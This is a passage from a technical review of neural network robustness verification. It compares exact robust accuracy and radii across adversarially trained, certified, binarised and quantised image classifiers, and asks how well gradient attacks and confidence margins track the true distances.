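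Marro and Lombardi also found that a straight line relating the pool's distances to the exact ones explained more than 99% of the variance on average, so one could correct the pool's overestimates almost exactly. But fitting such a line requires exact distances, which are available only for networks small enough to verify. Marro and Lombardi also left out the images for which the verifier couldn't prove that it had found the minimum, about 12% of the MNIST cases and 16% of the CIFAR-10 cases, and the attacks may have done better or worse on those.

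### What adversarial training changed

Carlini and colleagues compared the 35 cases in which the search had finished on both networks. With adversarial training, the mean targeted radius in those cases rose from 0.039 to 0.165, or from 10 grey levels to 42. They used only these cases because the two means in the first table, 0.038 and 0.193, come from different searches, which would make a direct comparison misleading.

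They described this as an improvement of 423%, but 0.165 is 4.2 times 0.039, which is an increase of 323%.

The 35 cases are also a selected group, since they include only searches that finished on the ordinary network, and those tended to have short distances. Averaging over all 90 combinations of image and wrong class avoids this selection. The mean on the ordinary network is at most 0.061. The mean on the adversarially trained network is at least 0.17, even if the nine searches that didn't finish there had distances of zero. Adversarial training therefore increased the mean targeted radius by a factor of at least 2.8.

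As far as Carlini and colleagues knew, this was the first proof that a defence had increased robustness. The proof covers ten images on one small network and doesn't show that the same training works as well on larger networks.

Carlini and colleagues also checked whether the network had overfitted to the attack used in training. Overfitting would make nearby adversarial examples harder for attacks to find without moving the examples much further away, so the gap between the attack's distance and the exact distance would widen. The gap didn't widen. Over the 35 shared cases, the exact search improved on the attack by 12.3% on the ordinary network and 11.2% on the adversarially trained one. They concluded that adversarial training doesn't overfit to a specific attack as long as that attack is strong.

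The comparison is limited because the network had trained on PGD examples, while the measured distances came from the Carlini–Wagner attack. An equal gap shows that the network hadn't become unusually hard for Carlini–Wagner to attack. It doesn't show how far PGD's distances were from the exact ones, which is where overfitting to PGD would appear first. The increase in the exact radii is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on any attack.

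The larger study also didn't reproduce the equal gap. Marro and Lombardi trained each of their six architectures both ordinarily and adversarially with PGD. In all six, the distance found by their pool of attacks was further from the exact distance after adversarial training. The difference was usually small. On the largest MNIST network the gap rose from 1.5% to 2.5%, and on the largest CIFAR-10 network from 1.6% to 4.4%. The biggest gap, on a small convolutional MNIST network, was 8.8%, compared with 4.5% after ordinary training.

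A wider gap can arise without overfitting, because when adversarial examples are further away, the attack has to cross more of the network's linear pieces to reach them, and each crossing can send it in the wrong direction. Results from a third kind of training are also evidence against a simple link. It combined PGD training with pruning and a penalty that encourages ReLUs to stay in one state, and it gave a smaller gap than ordinary training on two of the three CIFAR-10 architectures. Errors of a few per cent are also tiny compared with a fourfold increase in radius. If PGD training had mostly made adversarial examples harder to find, rather than moving them further away, the attacks would have overestimated the radius by far more.

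PGD training lowered accuracy moderately, by 1.6 to 5.1 percentage points on Marro and Lombardi's MNIST networks and by 2.7 to 4.5 points on their CIFAR-10 networks. The earlier experiment had left this effect unclear. Marro and Lombardi trained with changes of up to 0.05 on MNIST and two grey levels on CIFAR-10, which are smaller than the usual distances, so training with larger changes might lower accuracy more.

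In 7 of the 35 shared cases, the targeted radius was smaller on the adversarially trained network than on the ordinary one, by 12.8% on average. Even one such case can limit an image's robustness, because the robust radius can be no larger than the distance to any wrong class. If training moves eight wrong classes far away but brings the ninth slightly closer, the distance to the ninth still limits the radius. The seven cases could all come from one of the ten digit images or be spread over as many as seven.

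Carlini and colleagues took this as a reason to evaluate defences on many more inputs, but did not settle how to choose a representative set. Reluplex was too slow for that. It had failed to finish 52 of 90 searches on a network with 72 hidden units. Later in 2017, Tjeng and colleagues presented a verifier that found minimum distances 100 to 1,000 times faster and could check every image in the MNIST test set at a fixed distance.

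## Exact robust accuracy over whole test sets, 2017 to 2020

Tjeng and colleagues used this speed to determine a classifier's exact robust accuracy on a whole test set, which nobody had done before. The classifier was a small convolutional network for MNIST with 4,804 ReLUs, which Kolter and Wong had trained with a certified method at distance 0.1. It misclassifies 189 of the 10,000 unmodified test images, and another 249 have an adversarial example within 0.1, so its adversarial error is 4.38%. The verifier proved that the other 9,562 images have no adversarial example within that distance.

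Measuring robust accuracy at a fixed distance takes only one query per image. The verifier turns each query into a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. A ReLU needs such a variable only if its input can take both positive and negative values within the box around the image. The verifier therefore starts by bounding every unit's input with interval arithmetic, and uses slower linear programs only where the interval still contains zero. A unit whose input can't change sign within the box is *stable* and adds no cases to the problem. In the small certified network, only 121 of the 4,804 units on average were not provably stable. For over 95% of the images, the verifier didn't have to split the problem into cases, and the full test set took about ten hours on eight processors.

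Verification time therefore depends much more on training than on size. When Tjeng and colleagues trained a network with the same architecture adversarially, it had 546 possibly unstable units, and verifying an image took 136 seconds on average instead of 3.5. Certified training seems to stabilise units at exactly the distance it trains for. When Tjeng and colleagues enlarged the box around each image, the number of possibly unstable units in the certified network rose sharply just beyond 0.102. Two networks with other kinds of robust training showed no such jump.

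### Training methods at distance 0.1

Tjeng and colleagues checked five robustly trained MNIST networks at distance 0.1. In the table, clean error is the share of unchanged images that a network misclassifies, and adversarial error also counts these images. "Linear" and "semidefinite" refer to the type of optimisation problem that certified training uses to compute an upper bound on the loss.

| Network | Training | Clean error | Adversarial error | Unresolved images |
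| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large convolutional, 48,064 ReLUs | Certified (linear) | 1.19% | 2.73–2.74% | 1 |
| Small convolutional, 4,804 ReLUs | Certified (linear) | 1.89% | 4.38% | 0 |
| Small convolutional, 4,804 ReLUs | Adversarial | 0.96% | 4.21–7.21% | 300 |
| Fully connected, 400 ReLUs | Adversarial | 4.02% | 9.74% | 0 |
| Fully connected, 500 ReLUs | Certified (semidefinite) | 4.18% | 14.36–30.81% | 1,645 |

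The two small convolutional networks make the fairest comparison, but their robust accuracies can't be ranked. The adversarially trained network is more robust only if fewer than 17 of its 300 unresolved images have an adversarial example within 0.1. On the certified network, PGD found adversarial examples for 222 of the 249 vulnerable images. If it did equally well on the adversarially trained network, a rough estimate is that 27 of the unresolved images are vulnerable and the adversarial error is about 4.5%, so the two networks are practically tied.

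The certified network is clearly more robust if misclassified images are left out. Of the images it classifies correctly, 2.5% have an adversarial example within 0.1, compared with at least 3.3% for the adversarially trained network. However, the certified network classifies fewer images correctly.

The two fully connected networks can also be ranked, because even the lower end of the semidefinite-trained network's wide interval, 14.36%, is above the adversarially trained network's 9.74%. The ranking is weak evidence about the methods in general, since the networks also differ in depth and the adversarially trained one was trained at distance 0.15 instead of 0.1. The true error of the semidefinite-trained network is probably in the lower part of its interval. An existing certificate covered 372 of the unresolved images, which brings the upper end down to 27.09%. Tjeng and colleagues also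 set the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and the smallest 25% of the second layer's to zero. This barely changed the clean error and narrowed the interval to between 15.03% and 18.26%, though the result is strictly speaking a different network.

Xiao and colleagues later made adversarially trained networks easier to verify by adding a penalty for unstable ReLUs. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) lists the results of Xiao and colleagues, which can be compared with those of certified training on the same small architecture. At distance 0.1, the certified network has the lower adversarial error, 4.38% compared with between 5.62% and 5.67% for the adversarially trained network. The adversarially trained network does better at distance 0.3, where its error is between 18.3% and 19.3% and that of a certified network is 25.79%.

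This reversal comes almost entirely from clean error, which at 0.3 is 2.67% with adversarial training and 11.40% with certified training. Among correctly classified images, about 16% are vulnerable in the certified network and 16% to 17% in the adversarially trained one. On CIFAR-10 at two grey levels, where the two methods give almost the same clean error (about 39%), the certified network has the lower adversarial error, about 50% compared with at least 52%. Neither method was better overall, and a comparison at only one distance could have favoured either. These certified methods date from 2017 and 2018, and later ones lose much less accuracy.

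### One certified architecture from 0.1 to 0.4

Tjeng and colleagues also verified versions of the small certified network trained for larger distances. The table gives the results for four networks, each tested at the distance it was trained for.

| Distance | Clean error | Error found by PGD | Exact adversarial error | Upper bound from fast certificate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
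| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

The network trained for 0.4 fails on almost half of the test set, but it misclassifies more than half of those images even when they are unchanged. Its clean error of 26% is very poor for MNIST. Among the images that each network classifies correctly, the share with an adversarial example rises from 2.5% at 0.1 to 6.7%, 16% and 31%. These figures don't show how robustness is distributed within a single network, because each row uses a different network and a different test distance.

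Part of the lost accuracy may come from minimising a loose bound during training, which penalises the network for adversarial examples that don't exist. At 0.4, the certificate leaves 62.49% of images without a guarantee, although only 48.98% are misclassified or vulnerable. Network size seems to have mattered less. At 0.3, the large certified network has ten times as many ReLUs as the small one, but its clean error is only slightly lower (11.16%), and its adversarial error is about 24.2%.

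The number of possibly unstable units rises only from 121 at distance 0.1 to 173 at 0.4, even though each side of the box becomes four times as long. This is why the verifier could resolve every image at all four distances, in about 3.5 to 7.3 seconds on average.

### The adversarial examples that PGD missed

Exact results for every image show how often an attack misses an adversarial example that exists. At 0.1, PGD missed 27 of the 249 images that the network classifies correctly but that have an adversarial example within range, or 11%. It missed 18% at 0.2, 21% at 0.3 and 43% at 0.4, where it failed on 976 of 2,285 vulnerable images. Measured with PGD alone, the network's robust accuracy at 0.4 would be 60.8%, but the exact figure is 51.0%.

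Tjeng and colleagues grouped the vulnerable images by robust radius, in steps of 0.01, and ran PGD from one random starting point per image to find out which ones it misses. PGD nearly always succeeded when the radius was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the radius approached the allowed distance. They explained that PGD succeeds only if it starts in a region from which gradient steps lead to an adversarial example. If the radius is much smaller than the allowed distance, adversarial examples tend to fill more of the box, so more starting points lead to one.

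In the two-pixel example, which has a radius of 0.117, the region from which PGD succeeds also shrinks far more slowly than the adversarial region. When the allowed distance shrinks from 0.15 to 0.12, the adversarial share of the square falls from 1/36 to 1/2304, but the share of starting points from which PGD succeeds falls only from 22% to 17%.

The radius isn't the only factor, however. Among images with the same small radius, PGD failed more often on networks trained for larger distances.

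These misses qualify the claim that gradient attacks are nearly optimal. Carlini and colleagues had supported that claim by measuring distances, finding an average gap of about 12% between the adversarial examples found by a good attack and the nearest ones. But a small error in distance can become a large error in robust accuracy. Suppose an attack always finds adversarial examples 11% further away than the nearest one. At an allowed distance of 0.4, it would miss every image whose nearest adversarial example is between 0.36 and 0.4 away. The error is negligible if few images fall in that range, but if many do, the attack greatly overstates robust accuracy. Tjeng and colleagues pointed out that someone could exploit this by training a network to have as many adversarial examples as possible just inside the allowed distance, which would make it look robust under PGD when it isn't.

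Xiao and colleagues' small network for distance 0.3 comes close to this, presumably by accident. Its robust accuracy is 92.05% when measured with PGD but actually at most 81.7%, so PGD missed about two thirds of the vulnerable images. Because the network was trained on PGD examples, this may be the overfitting to PGD that Carlini and colleagues' measurements couldn't rule out. It could also be a side effect of the stability penalty. The miss rate alone doesn't show how far PGD's distances were from the exact ones.

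Better use of gradients removes many of the misses. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, identified three reasons why PGD fails on networks that aren't robust:

- If the logit margin is very large, the loss rounds to zero and so does its gradient. Aiming for the class with the second-highest score avoids this.
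- The gradient ignores inactive ReLUs that the next step would activate, as in the two-pixel example. Replacing the ReLU with a smooth curve when computing the gradient helps.
- Some kinds of training increase the number of steps PGD needs. Starting in a direction where the gradient changes quickly saves steps.

Lee and Chandrakasan tested their corrections on some of the networks that Tjeng and colleagues had verified. On the large certified MNIST network at 0.3, the original PGD attack had missed 34% of the images known to be vulnerable. PGD with five random starts missed 24%, and the corrected version missed 11%. The corrected attack therefore found about 16% more vulnerable images than five-start PGD, a modest improvement. On a certified CIFAR-10 network at eight grey levels, the corrections reduced the misses from 18% to 3%. These results count somewhat against Mądry and colleagues'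 conjecture about PGD. Lee and Chandrakasan acknowledged that there may be other causes of failure.

Attacks have kept improving. For several years the standard has been AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, built ensembles by choosing attacks from a large pool and setting how much computation each one gets. Each attack looks for the adversarial example nearest to the image, and the ensemble keeps the closest one found. In L-infinity distance, their ensembles did at least as well as AutoAttack on up to 10 of 13 defended networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. This tightens the upper bound on robust accuracy, but Scionis and colleagues measured success against the best result from their own pool, so the remaining gap to the exact value on these networks is unknown.

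Rankings also depended heavily on the chosen distance, as in the comparison between adversarial and certified training. Replacing the usual L-infinity distance for ImageNet with a different one moved all ten networks by at least two places.

### Networks with one-bit weights

Jia and Rinard avoided floating-point rounding by verifying binarised networks, in which each weight is −1 or 1 (or 0, if training has removed it) and each hidden unit outputs 0 or 1. A hidden unit's output depends only on whether enough of its inputs have the right value. This is a logical condition, so a solver for logic problems can handle it exactly.

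Jia and Rinard also rounded the input pixels to steps twice as large as the allowed distance. At a distance of 0.3 the steps are 0.6, so every pixel below 0.3 becomes 0, and an attacker can move any pixel by at most one step. This rounding, combined with training that keeps the logical conditions simple, made verification hundreds to thousands of times faster than for real-valued networks. At a distance of 0.1, the small MNIST network took 0.016 seconds per image, compared with 5.5 seconds for Xiao and colleagues' real-valued network.

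The table gives exact robust accuracy, with clean accuracy in brackets. Jia and Rinard's verifier resolved every image. The real-valued network has ranges because verification timed out on some images.

| Dataset and distance | Binarised, small | Binarised, large | Real-valued, small |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 89.3% (97.4%) | 91.7% (97.5%) | 94.3–94.4% (98.7%) |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 66.4% (94.3%) | 77.6% (96.4%) | 80.7–81.7% (97.3%) |
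| CIFAR-10, 2 grey levels | 26.1% (46.6%) | 30.5% (47.4%) | 45.9–47.8% (61.1%) |
| CIFAR-10, 8 grey levels | 18.9% (37.8%) | 22.6% (35.0%) | 20.3–22.7% (40.5%) |

Jia and Rinard described the robust accuracy of their networks as comparable to that of real-valued ones in most cases. That is fair for CIFAR-10 at eight grey levels, but at two grey levels even the large binarised network is at least 15 percentage points behind the small real-valued one. Lower clean accuracy explains only part of this gap. At two grey levels, the small binarised network is robust on 56% of the images it classifies correctly, and the small real-valued network on at least 75%. The networks also differed in training and input rounding, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of precision. One-bit weights make a network's robustness much easier to measure, but the comparison gives no sign that they increase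 it.

The binarised networks also show how misleading PGD can be when gradients are poor. The function that turns a unit's input into 0 or 1 is flat almost everywhere, so its true gradient is zero and PGD has to use the slope of a smoother function instead. On the eight binarised networks in the table, PGD missed 30% to 66% of the vulnerable images.

Errors of this size can change which training method looks best. Jia and Rinard trained the large CIFAR-10 network for eight grey levels with three versions of the substitute slope. Under PGD, the second and third versions had almost the same robust accuracy, 24.98% and 24.69%. Their exact robust accuracies were 14.70% and 20.08%, so the third version was better by 5.38 percentage points. Jia and Rinard then used the verifier to generate adversarial examples for training images on which PGD repeatedly failed to find any. Adding these examples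 to the training raised the exact robust accuracy to 22.55%.

### Between one bit and full precision

Many phones and embedded devices run quantised networks, which store weights and intermediate values as whole numbers of, say, eight bits. In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) proved by example that a robustness result for one precision may not hold at another, and that adding bits can make an image robust, then vulnerable, then robust again.

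Because of rounding, a network can be right with one fractional binary digit, wrong with two and right again with three. For example, 5/16 rounds to 1/2 with one digit, to 1/4 with two and to 3/8 with three. If the correct class needs a value above 0.3, only the two-digit network gets it wrong.

Giacobbe and colleagues then trained one MNIST network with 96 hidden units and rounded it to several precisions between 6 and 10 bits. They checked the first 300 test images with a verifier that reproduces the rounded network's whole-number arithmetic exactly, allowing changes of one grey level for the first 200 images and two for the rest. The median time per image rose from 18 minutes at 6 bits to almost nine hours at 10 bits. The verifier produced results at every precision for 244 images. The last row of the table is calculated from the difference between the two accuracies.

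| Bits | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Real-valued |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean accuracy | 73.4% | 91.8% | 92.2% | 94.3% | 95.5% | 94.7% |
| Robust accuracy | 69.7% | 86.5% | 88.9% | 91.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Images classified correctly but vulnerable | 9 | 13 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 8 |

Robust accuracy rose with precision, but only because clean accuracy did. The number of correctly classified images that had an adversarial example showed no trend. For a quarter of the images, the real-valued network was robust and the 6-bit network was not, but the 6-bit network misclassified most of those images even when they were unchanged. At 9 and 10 bits, the real-valued result was wrong for only 2 of the 244 images. As the theory allows, some images were robust at 7 bits but vulnerable at 9 and 10.

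A gradient attack designed for quantised networks found every vulnerable image at 10 bits and on the real-valued network. From 6 to 9 bits, it missed 11 of the 37 cases in which a network classified an image correctly but an adversarial example existed. The counts are small, and the changes to the images were tiny by MNIST standards, so these results only suggest that gradient attacks become less reliable as precision falls. Results for binarised networks, which cover far more images, also suggest this.

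Larger studies of this kind are difficult. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) proved in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* that verifying a quantised network bit by bit is PSPACE-hard. Most computer scientists believe this makes it harder than verifying a real-valued network, which is NP-complete.

Later work found a clearer benefit from extra bits when networks were trained to account for rounding instead of being rounded after training. *QVIP* (2022) reports that these networks had similar accuracy at different precisions, but that more bits could greatly improve their robustness. This is consistent with Giacobbe and colleagues' examples, because a network can become more robust on average while becoming less robust on some images. *QEBVerif* (2022) also found less robustness with fewer bits in 30 verification tasks, and suggested that coarse rounding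 can magnify a small change in the input as it passes through the hidden units. The QVIP networks had fewer than 900 units, and neither result shows how precision affects the robustness of larger networks.

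## Whether confidence predicts the true radius, 2020 to 2025

A verifier can take minutes or hours to find one exact radius, and for large networks it may never finish. The network already computes a confidence score with every prediction, so if confident predictions reliably had large radii, checking the scores could replace much of the verification. Whether they do is partly a mathematical question and partly a question of how trained networks behave.

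### What can be proved

Multiplying all of a network's scores by the same positive constant leaves the highest score highest at every input, so every label and radius stays the same. But the confidence changes, because softmax depends on the gaps between scores. In the two-pixel example, the correct class leads by 0.4 at the input (0.6, 0.6), which gives a confidence of 60%. Multiplying the scores by 10 raises the lead to 4 and the confidence to 98%, but the radius is still 7/60. Confidence therefore can't show which of two networks is more robust.

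Within one network, confidence could still rank the inputs correctly. The logit margin is safer for this than the softmax probability, because rescaling the logits can reorder the probabilities when there are more than two classes. For example, a ten-class network might classify two images. On image A, the top logit exceeds one other by 1 and the remaining eight by so much that they barely affect the probability, so the confidence is 73%. On image B, the top logit exceeds each of the other nine by 2, and the confidence is 45%. Tripling all the logits raises the confidence to 95% on A and 98% on B. This reverses the order of the probabilities, but B has the larger logit margin both before and after.

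For a linear classifier, the margin determines the radius through the same sum that explains the fast gradient sign method. Moving every pixel by ε in the worst direction lowers the margin of class k over class j by ε times the L1 norm ‖wₖ − wⱼ‖₁, the sum of the absolute differences between their weights. The two classes' scores therefore become equal at a distance of the margin divided by ‖wₖ − wⱼ‖₁, provided no pixel reaches 0 or 1 first.

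With two classes there is only one norm, so the margin ranks all images correctly. With more classes, each competing class has its own norm, so the class with the second-highest score may not be the nearest. For example, a lead of 1 over a class with norm 10 gives a distance of 0.1, while a lead of 2 over a class with norm 40 gives a distance of 0.05.

Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier*, derived the same relation for Euclidean distance and expressed it in terms of the loss. For a two-class linear classifier, the loss on a correctly classified image determines the image's radius exactly. With more classes, the loss only narrows the radius to a range, because one close rival class can produce the same loss as several distant ones.

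For other networks, the margin gives only a lower bound on the true radius. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the lead, meaning the most the lead can change per unit of distance. A lead of m then can't reach zero within a distance of m/L. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023) take the smallest m/L over all the wrong classes as a certified radius, and train networks to increase it (*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*). If L is a local constant that holds only within distance t of the image, the guaranteed radius is the smaller of m/L and t.

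The true radius is the lead divided by the *average* rate at which the lead falls along the shortest path to the boundary. The margin therefore ranks two images wrongly whenever the larger lead falls fast enough to give that image the smaller radius. In the two-pixel example, (0.9, 0.7) has a larger lead than (0.6, 0.6) but a smaller radius, because its lead falls at a rate of 6 all the way to the boundary, compared with an average of about 3.4 for (0.6, 0.6).

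A small Lipschitz constant L doesn't prevent such reversals. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, point out that it only limits how large the margin can be at a given distance from the boundary. If L is 1, one image could have a margin of 0.5 and a radius of 0.6, and another a margin of 0.4 and a radius of 0.8. Both satisfy the limit, but the image with the larger margin has the smaller radius. Fazlyab and colleagues note that increasing the logit margin during training doesn't necessarily increase the distance to the boundary, for example when the scores change rapidly near it.

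Confidence can rank inputs well by true radius only if the margin falls at a similar rate across inputs, or at least if that rate varies less than the margin itself. A trained network is not mathematically guaranteed to meet this condition.

### How well the margin ranks images

Giraudon and colleagues claimed that in any deep network trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, the radius grows approximately linearly with a function of that loss. With two classes, this function equals the lead. They tested the claim on 100 images per network. For a linear classifier on MNIST, a straight line explained 93% of the variance in the radius. They also saw a linear trend, with some outliers, for a convolutional network on MNIST and a residual network on CIFAR-10.

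This is weak evidence about true radii, because each radius was estimated by trying up to 5,000 random directions. A random change usually has to be much larger than the smallest adversarial change to cross a decision boundary. On a linear classifier, this inflates every radius by a similar factor and leaves their order mostly intact. On a deep network, the nearest adversarial example may lie in a narrow region that random directions almost never hit, so the estimates reflect resistance to random noise more than the true radius.

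The same study illustrates why confidence is a poor way to compare the robustness of networks. Giraudon and colleagues estimated the radius for 60 images on two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained ordinarily and one adversarially. The mean was about three times as large on the adversarially trained network (7.1 compared with 2.4), but the radius per unit of their loss function was six times as large. This suggests that the more robust network was less confident.

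Ngnawé and colleagues ran a much larger test. They call a network *margin-consistent* if the logit margin puts all inputs in the same order as their radius, the distance to the boundary. They proved that the margin can replace the radius as a test of robustness exactly when the network is margin-consistent. In such a network, for every distance ε, some margin threshold separates the inputs with radii above ε from the rest. In any other network, the margin puts at least two inputs in the wrong order, and no threshold classifies both correctly when ε lies between their radii.

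Real networks are margin-consistent only to a degree. Ngnawé and colleagues measured that degree with Kendall's rank correlation, τ. If there are no ties, the margin and the distance put a randomly chosen pair of images in the same order with probability (1 + τ)/2. The researchers tested 32 robustly trained networks on all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

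| Networks | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order | Robust images flagged when catching 95% of vulnerable ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 on CIFAR-10 | 0.68–0.82 | 84–91% | 13–33% |
| 13 on CIFAR-100 | 0.74–0.85 | 87–93% | 12–30% |
| First exception, CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 72% | 83% |
| Second exception, CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 64% | 83% |

The last column shows how well the margin detects images that have an adversarial example within eight grey levels. It works fairly well on most of the networks, but on the other two, a threshold high enough to catch 95% of the vulnerable images would also flag most of the robust ones.

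Low robust accuracy alone doesn't explain the exceptions. The network with τ of 0.43 has an estimated robust accuracy of 64%, among the highest in the sample, and Ngnawé and colleagues found that the correlation doesn't depend on robust accuracy. Both exceptions come from training methods designed to increase the distance to the boundary directly. I suspect this is the reason, since such methods can move the boundary without making the scores reflect the move, but two networks are too few to establish it.

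Even in the two exceptions, the networks' internal features contained more information about distance than the margin did. Ngnawé and colleagues used 5,000 training images to train a small additional network that takes the last hidden layer's output and predicts the distance. Using its predictions instead of the margin raised the correlation with the distance from 0.28 to 0.57 in one exception and from 0.43 to 0.62 in the other.

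For the networks where the margin does predict the true radius, they suggest that distances in the last hidden layer are roughly proportional to distances in pixels, at least in directions towards the boundary. The scores are a linear function of that layer, so the margin would then track the pixel distance. They found a correlation for each step of this explanation.

All these distances come from the FAB attack, which looks for the nearest adversarial example, so they are upper bounds on the true radii. To check these estimates, Ngnawé and colleagues compared the share of images whose estimated distances exceeded eight grey levels with the robust accuracy found by AutoAttack. The average difference was 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100. But AutoAttack also relies on attacks, so both methods could miss the same adversarial examples.

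If the attack's errors are unrelated to the margin, they mostly add noise, and the true correlation is probably higher than the measured one. If the attack does worse on confident images, it overstates the radii that the margin predicts to be large, and the true correlation is lower. Marro and Lombardi's exact distances are somewhat reassuring, because the distances found by their pool of attacks were almost perfectly linear in the exact ones. But their networks were far smaller, and they used seven attacks instead of one. I expect the correlation would hold under exact measurement on most of these networks, but no complete verifier can yet check this at their size.

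The results also don't cover ordinarily trained networks. Ngnawé and colleagues left these out because practically every image is vulnerable at the usual distances, so a detector would have few robust images to distinguish from vulnerable ones. The margin might still rank images by their small radii in such networks, but this experiment doesn't test that.

### Radii of correct and incorrect predictions

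Another way to connect confidence with distance is to ask whether misclassified images lie closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones. For a misclassified image, the radius is the distance at which the network's label changes, whether or not the new label is correct.

In *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) used a complete verifier to measure robustness radii on a small MNIST network with three hidden layers of 30 units and 95.8% accuracy. They tested the first 100 correctly classified test images, the first 100 misclassified ones, and 100 adversarial examples from each of four attack settings. Binary search found each radius to within 0.001, and each query took 11 seconds on average. The correctly classified images had much larger radii than any of the other groups.

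The exact radii appear only in a plot. The averages below come from a fast certificate, so they are lower bounds, and each covers only ten images.

| Images | Fully connected, MNIST | Convolutional, MNIST | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctly classified | 0.0227 | 0.0175 | 0.0017 |
| Misclassified | 0.0056 | 0.0064 | 0.0009 |
| Fast gradient sign, step of 0.1 | 0.0091 | 0.0055 | 0.0017 |
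| Fast gradient sign, step of 0.05 | 0.0066 | 0.0032 | 0.0016 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.0020 | 0.0021 | 0.0003 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.0009 | 0.0011 | 0.0002 |

The first column is for the network with exact radii, so its certified radii can be checked against them. Every nonzero certified radius was between 44% and 100% of the exact one. The exact average for the ten misclassified images is therefore at most about 0.013, unless some of the zeros correspond to larger exact radii. The exact average for the correctly classified images is at least 0.0227, so on this network the difference between the two groups isn't an artefact of the certificate.

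The convolutional networks have no such check. Liu and colleagues couldn't compute exact radii for the MNIST one even after several days. A certificate can be looser for some groups of images than for others, so the second and third columns are only suggestive. But correctly classified images had the larger average on all the networks the team trained, across various sizes and activation functions.

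A simpler explanation for the adversarial examples' small radii is that Carlini–Wagner and HopSkipJump search for the closest adversarial example, so they stop just across the boundary, where a small change is enough to cross back. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by a fixed amount and can land well beyond the boundary, and its examples had larger radii. On CIFAR-10, their average radius matched that of correctly classified images, which Liu and colleagues attributed to the network's accuracy of only 74%.

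This matters because they wanted to reject any input whose certified radius is too small. On the convolutional MNIST network, a threshold of 0.01 rejected 75% of the misclassified images and at least 95% of the adversarial examples from each attack, but only 3% of the correctly classified images. They acknowledged that attackers who know about the check could look for adversarial examples with large radii, though they believed such examples would be hard to find on an accurate network. They didn't test an attack of that kind.

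Liu and colleagues showed that small radii are associated with mistakes, but they didn't compare the radii with confidence. Yan and Weng (2025) made that comparison in *RAT*, using each as a score for detecting misclassified images. They report the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen mistake, which is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. For a wide residual network with standard training on CIFAR-10, the probability was 0.898 using softmax confidence and 0.926 using the estimated radius.

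The measure depends only on how a score orders the images, so two scores that ranked them identically would give the same result. The estimated radius therefore contains information that confidence lacks.

One of Yan and Weng's estimates shows where that information comes from. It picks the direction in which the loss rises fastest, measures how quickly each lead falls at the start of that path, and divides the lead by this rate. This is the linear estimate of the radius, so it corrects the margin for local steepness and for nothing else. On a second CIFAR-10 network, trained to separate correct and incorrect images by radius, the correction raised the result from 0.937 for softmax confidence to 0.957. A much slower search with PGD reached 0.965. Most of the improvement thus came from the rate of fall at the image itself, the quantity that the derivation above identifies as missing from the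 margin. (Part of it may come from using leads instead of softmax probabilities.)

The advantage didn't carry over to ImageNet. On a residual network trained in the same way, the estimated radius scored 0.847 and softmax confidence scored 0.868. Yan and Weng used the fast gradient sign method there, which can greatly overestimate distances, so a better attack might have changed the order. Or distance to the boundary may be a worse sign of error when there are a thousand classes, many of them similar.

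In another of their experiments, adversarial training of a smaller residual network raised the median estimated radius from 0.00089 to 0.0033 for correct predictions and from 0.00017 to 0.00049 for mistakes. But the probability that a correct prediction had a larger estimated radius than a mistake stayed at about 0.83. A network can thus become several times more robust without its radii becoming any better at identifying errors.

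These radii are all estimates, and none come from a verifier. That hardly matters for detecting mistakes, because the estimates only need to work as a score, but it makes them weaker evidence about the true radii. Still, it is encouraging that the more thorough search separated the two groups slightly better.

### Guarantees above a confidence threshold

Verifiers can also test the link between confidence and distance for all possible inputs at once, by checking whether every input with confidence above some threshold has a radius above ε. Without the threshold, no useful classifier could pass, because some inputs are always right next to a boundary. With a high enough threshold, the property always holds, because a lead of more than Lε can't disappear within distance ε, where L bounds how fast the lead can change. The lowest threshold that works is therefore the quantity of interest.

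Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, compute this threshold as a logit margin. Their verifier extends the one by Tjeng and colleagues. It puts two copies of the network into one mixed-integer program, one for an input and one for its changed version, and searches for the largest margin in the first copy at which the second still gives a different answer. If it reaches the time limit, three hours in this paper, it returns a lower and an upper bound on that margin. It handles L-infinity changes and six other kinds, including brightness changes, small rotations and blacked-out squares.

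On an MNIST network with 20 hidden units, brightening an image by up to 0.1 was guaranteed not to change the predicted class if the image's confidence margin was above 15% of the highest margin any input can reach. For brightening by up to 0.25, the threshold was 28%. The most confident real digits reach 29%, so the second guarantee covers only digits with nearly the highest confidence in the dataset.

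Across all networks and types of change, the upper bound on the threshold averaged 90% of the highest margin in the dataset, or 69% when rotations and translations were excluded. In some cases the bound was three times the highest margin, so the guarantee covered no real image.

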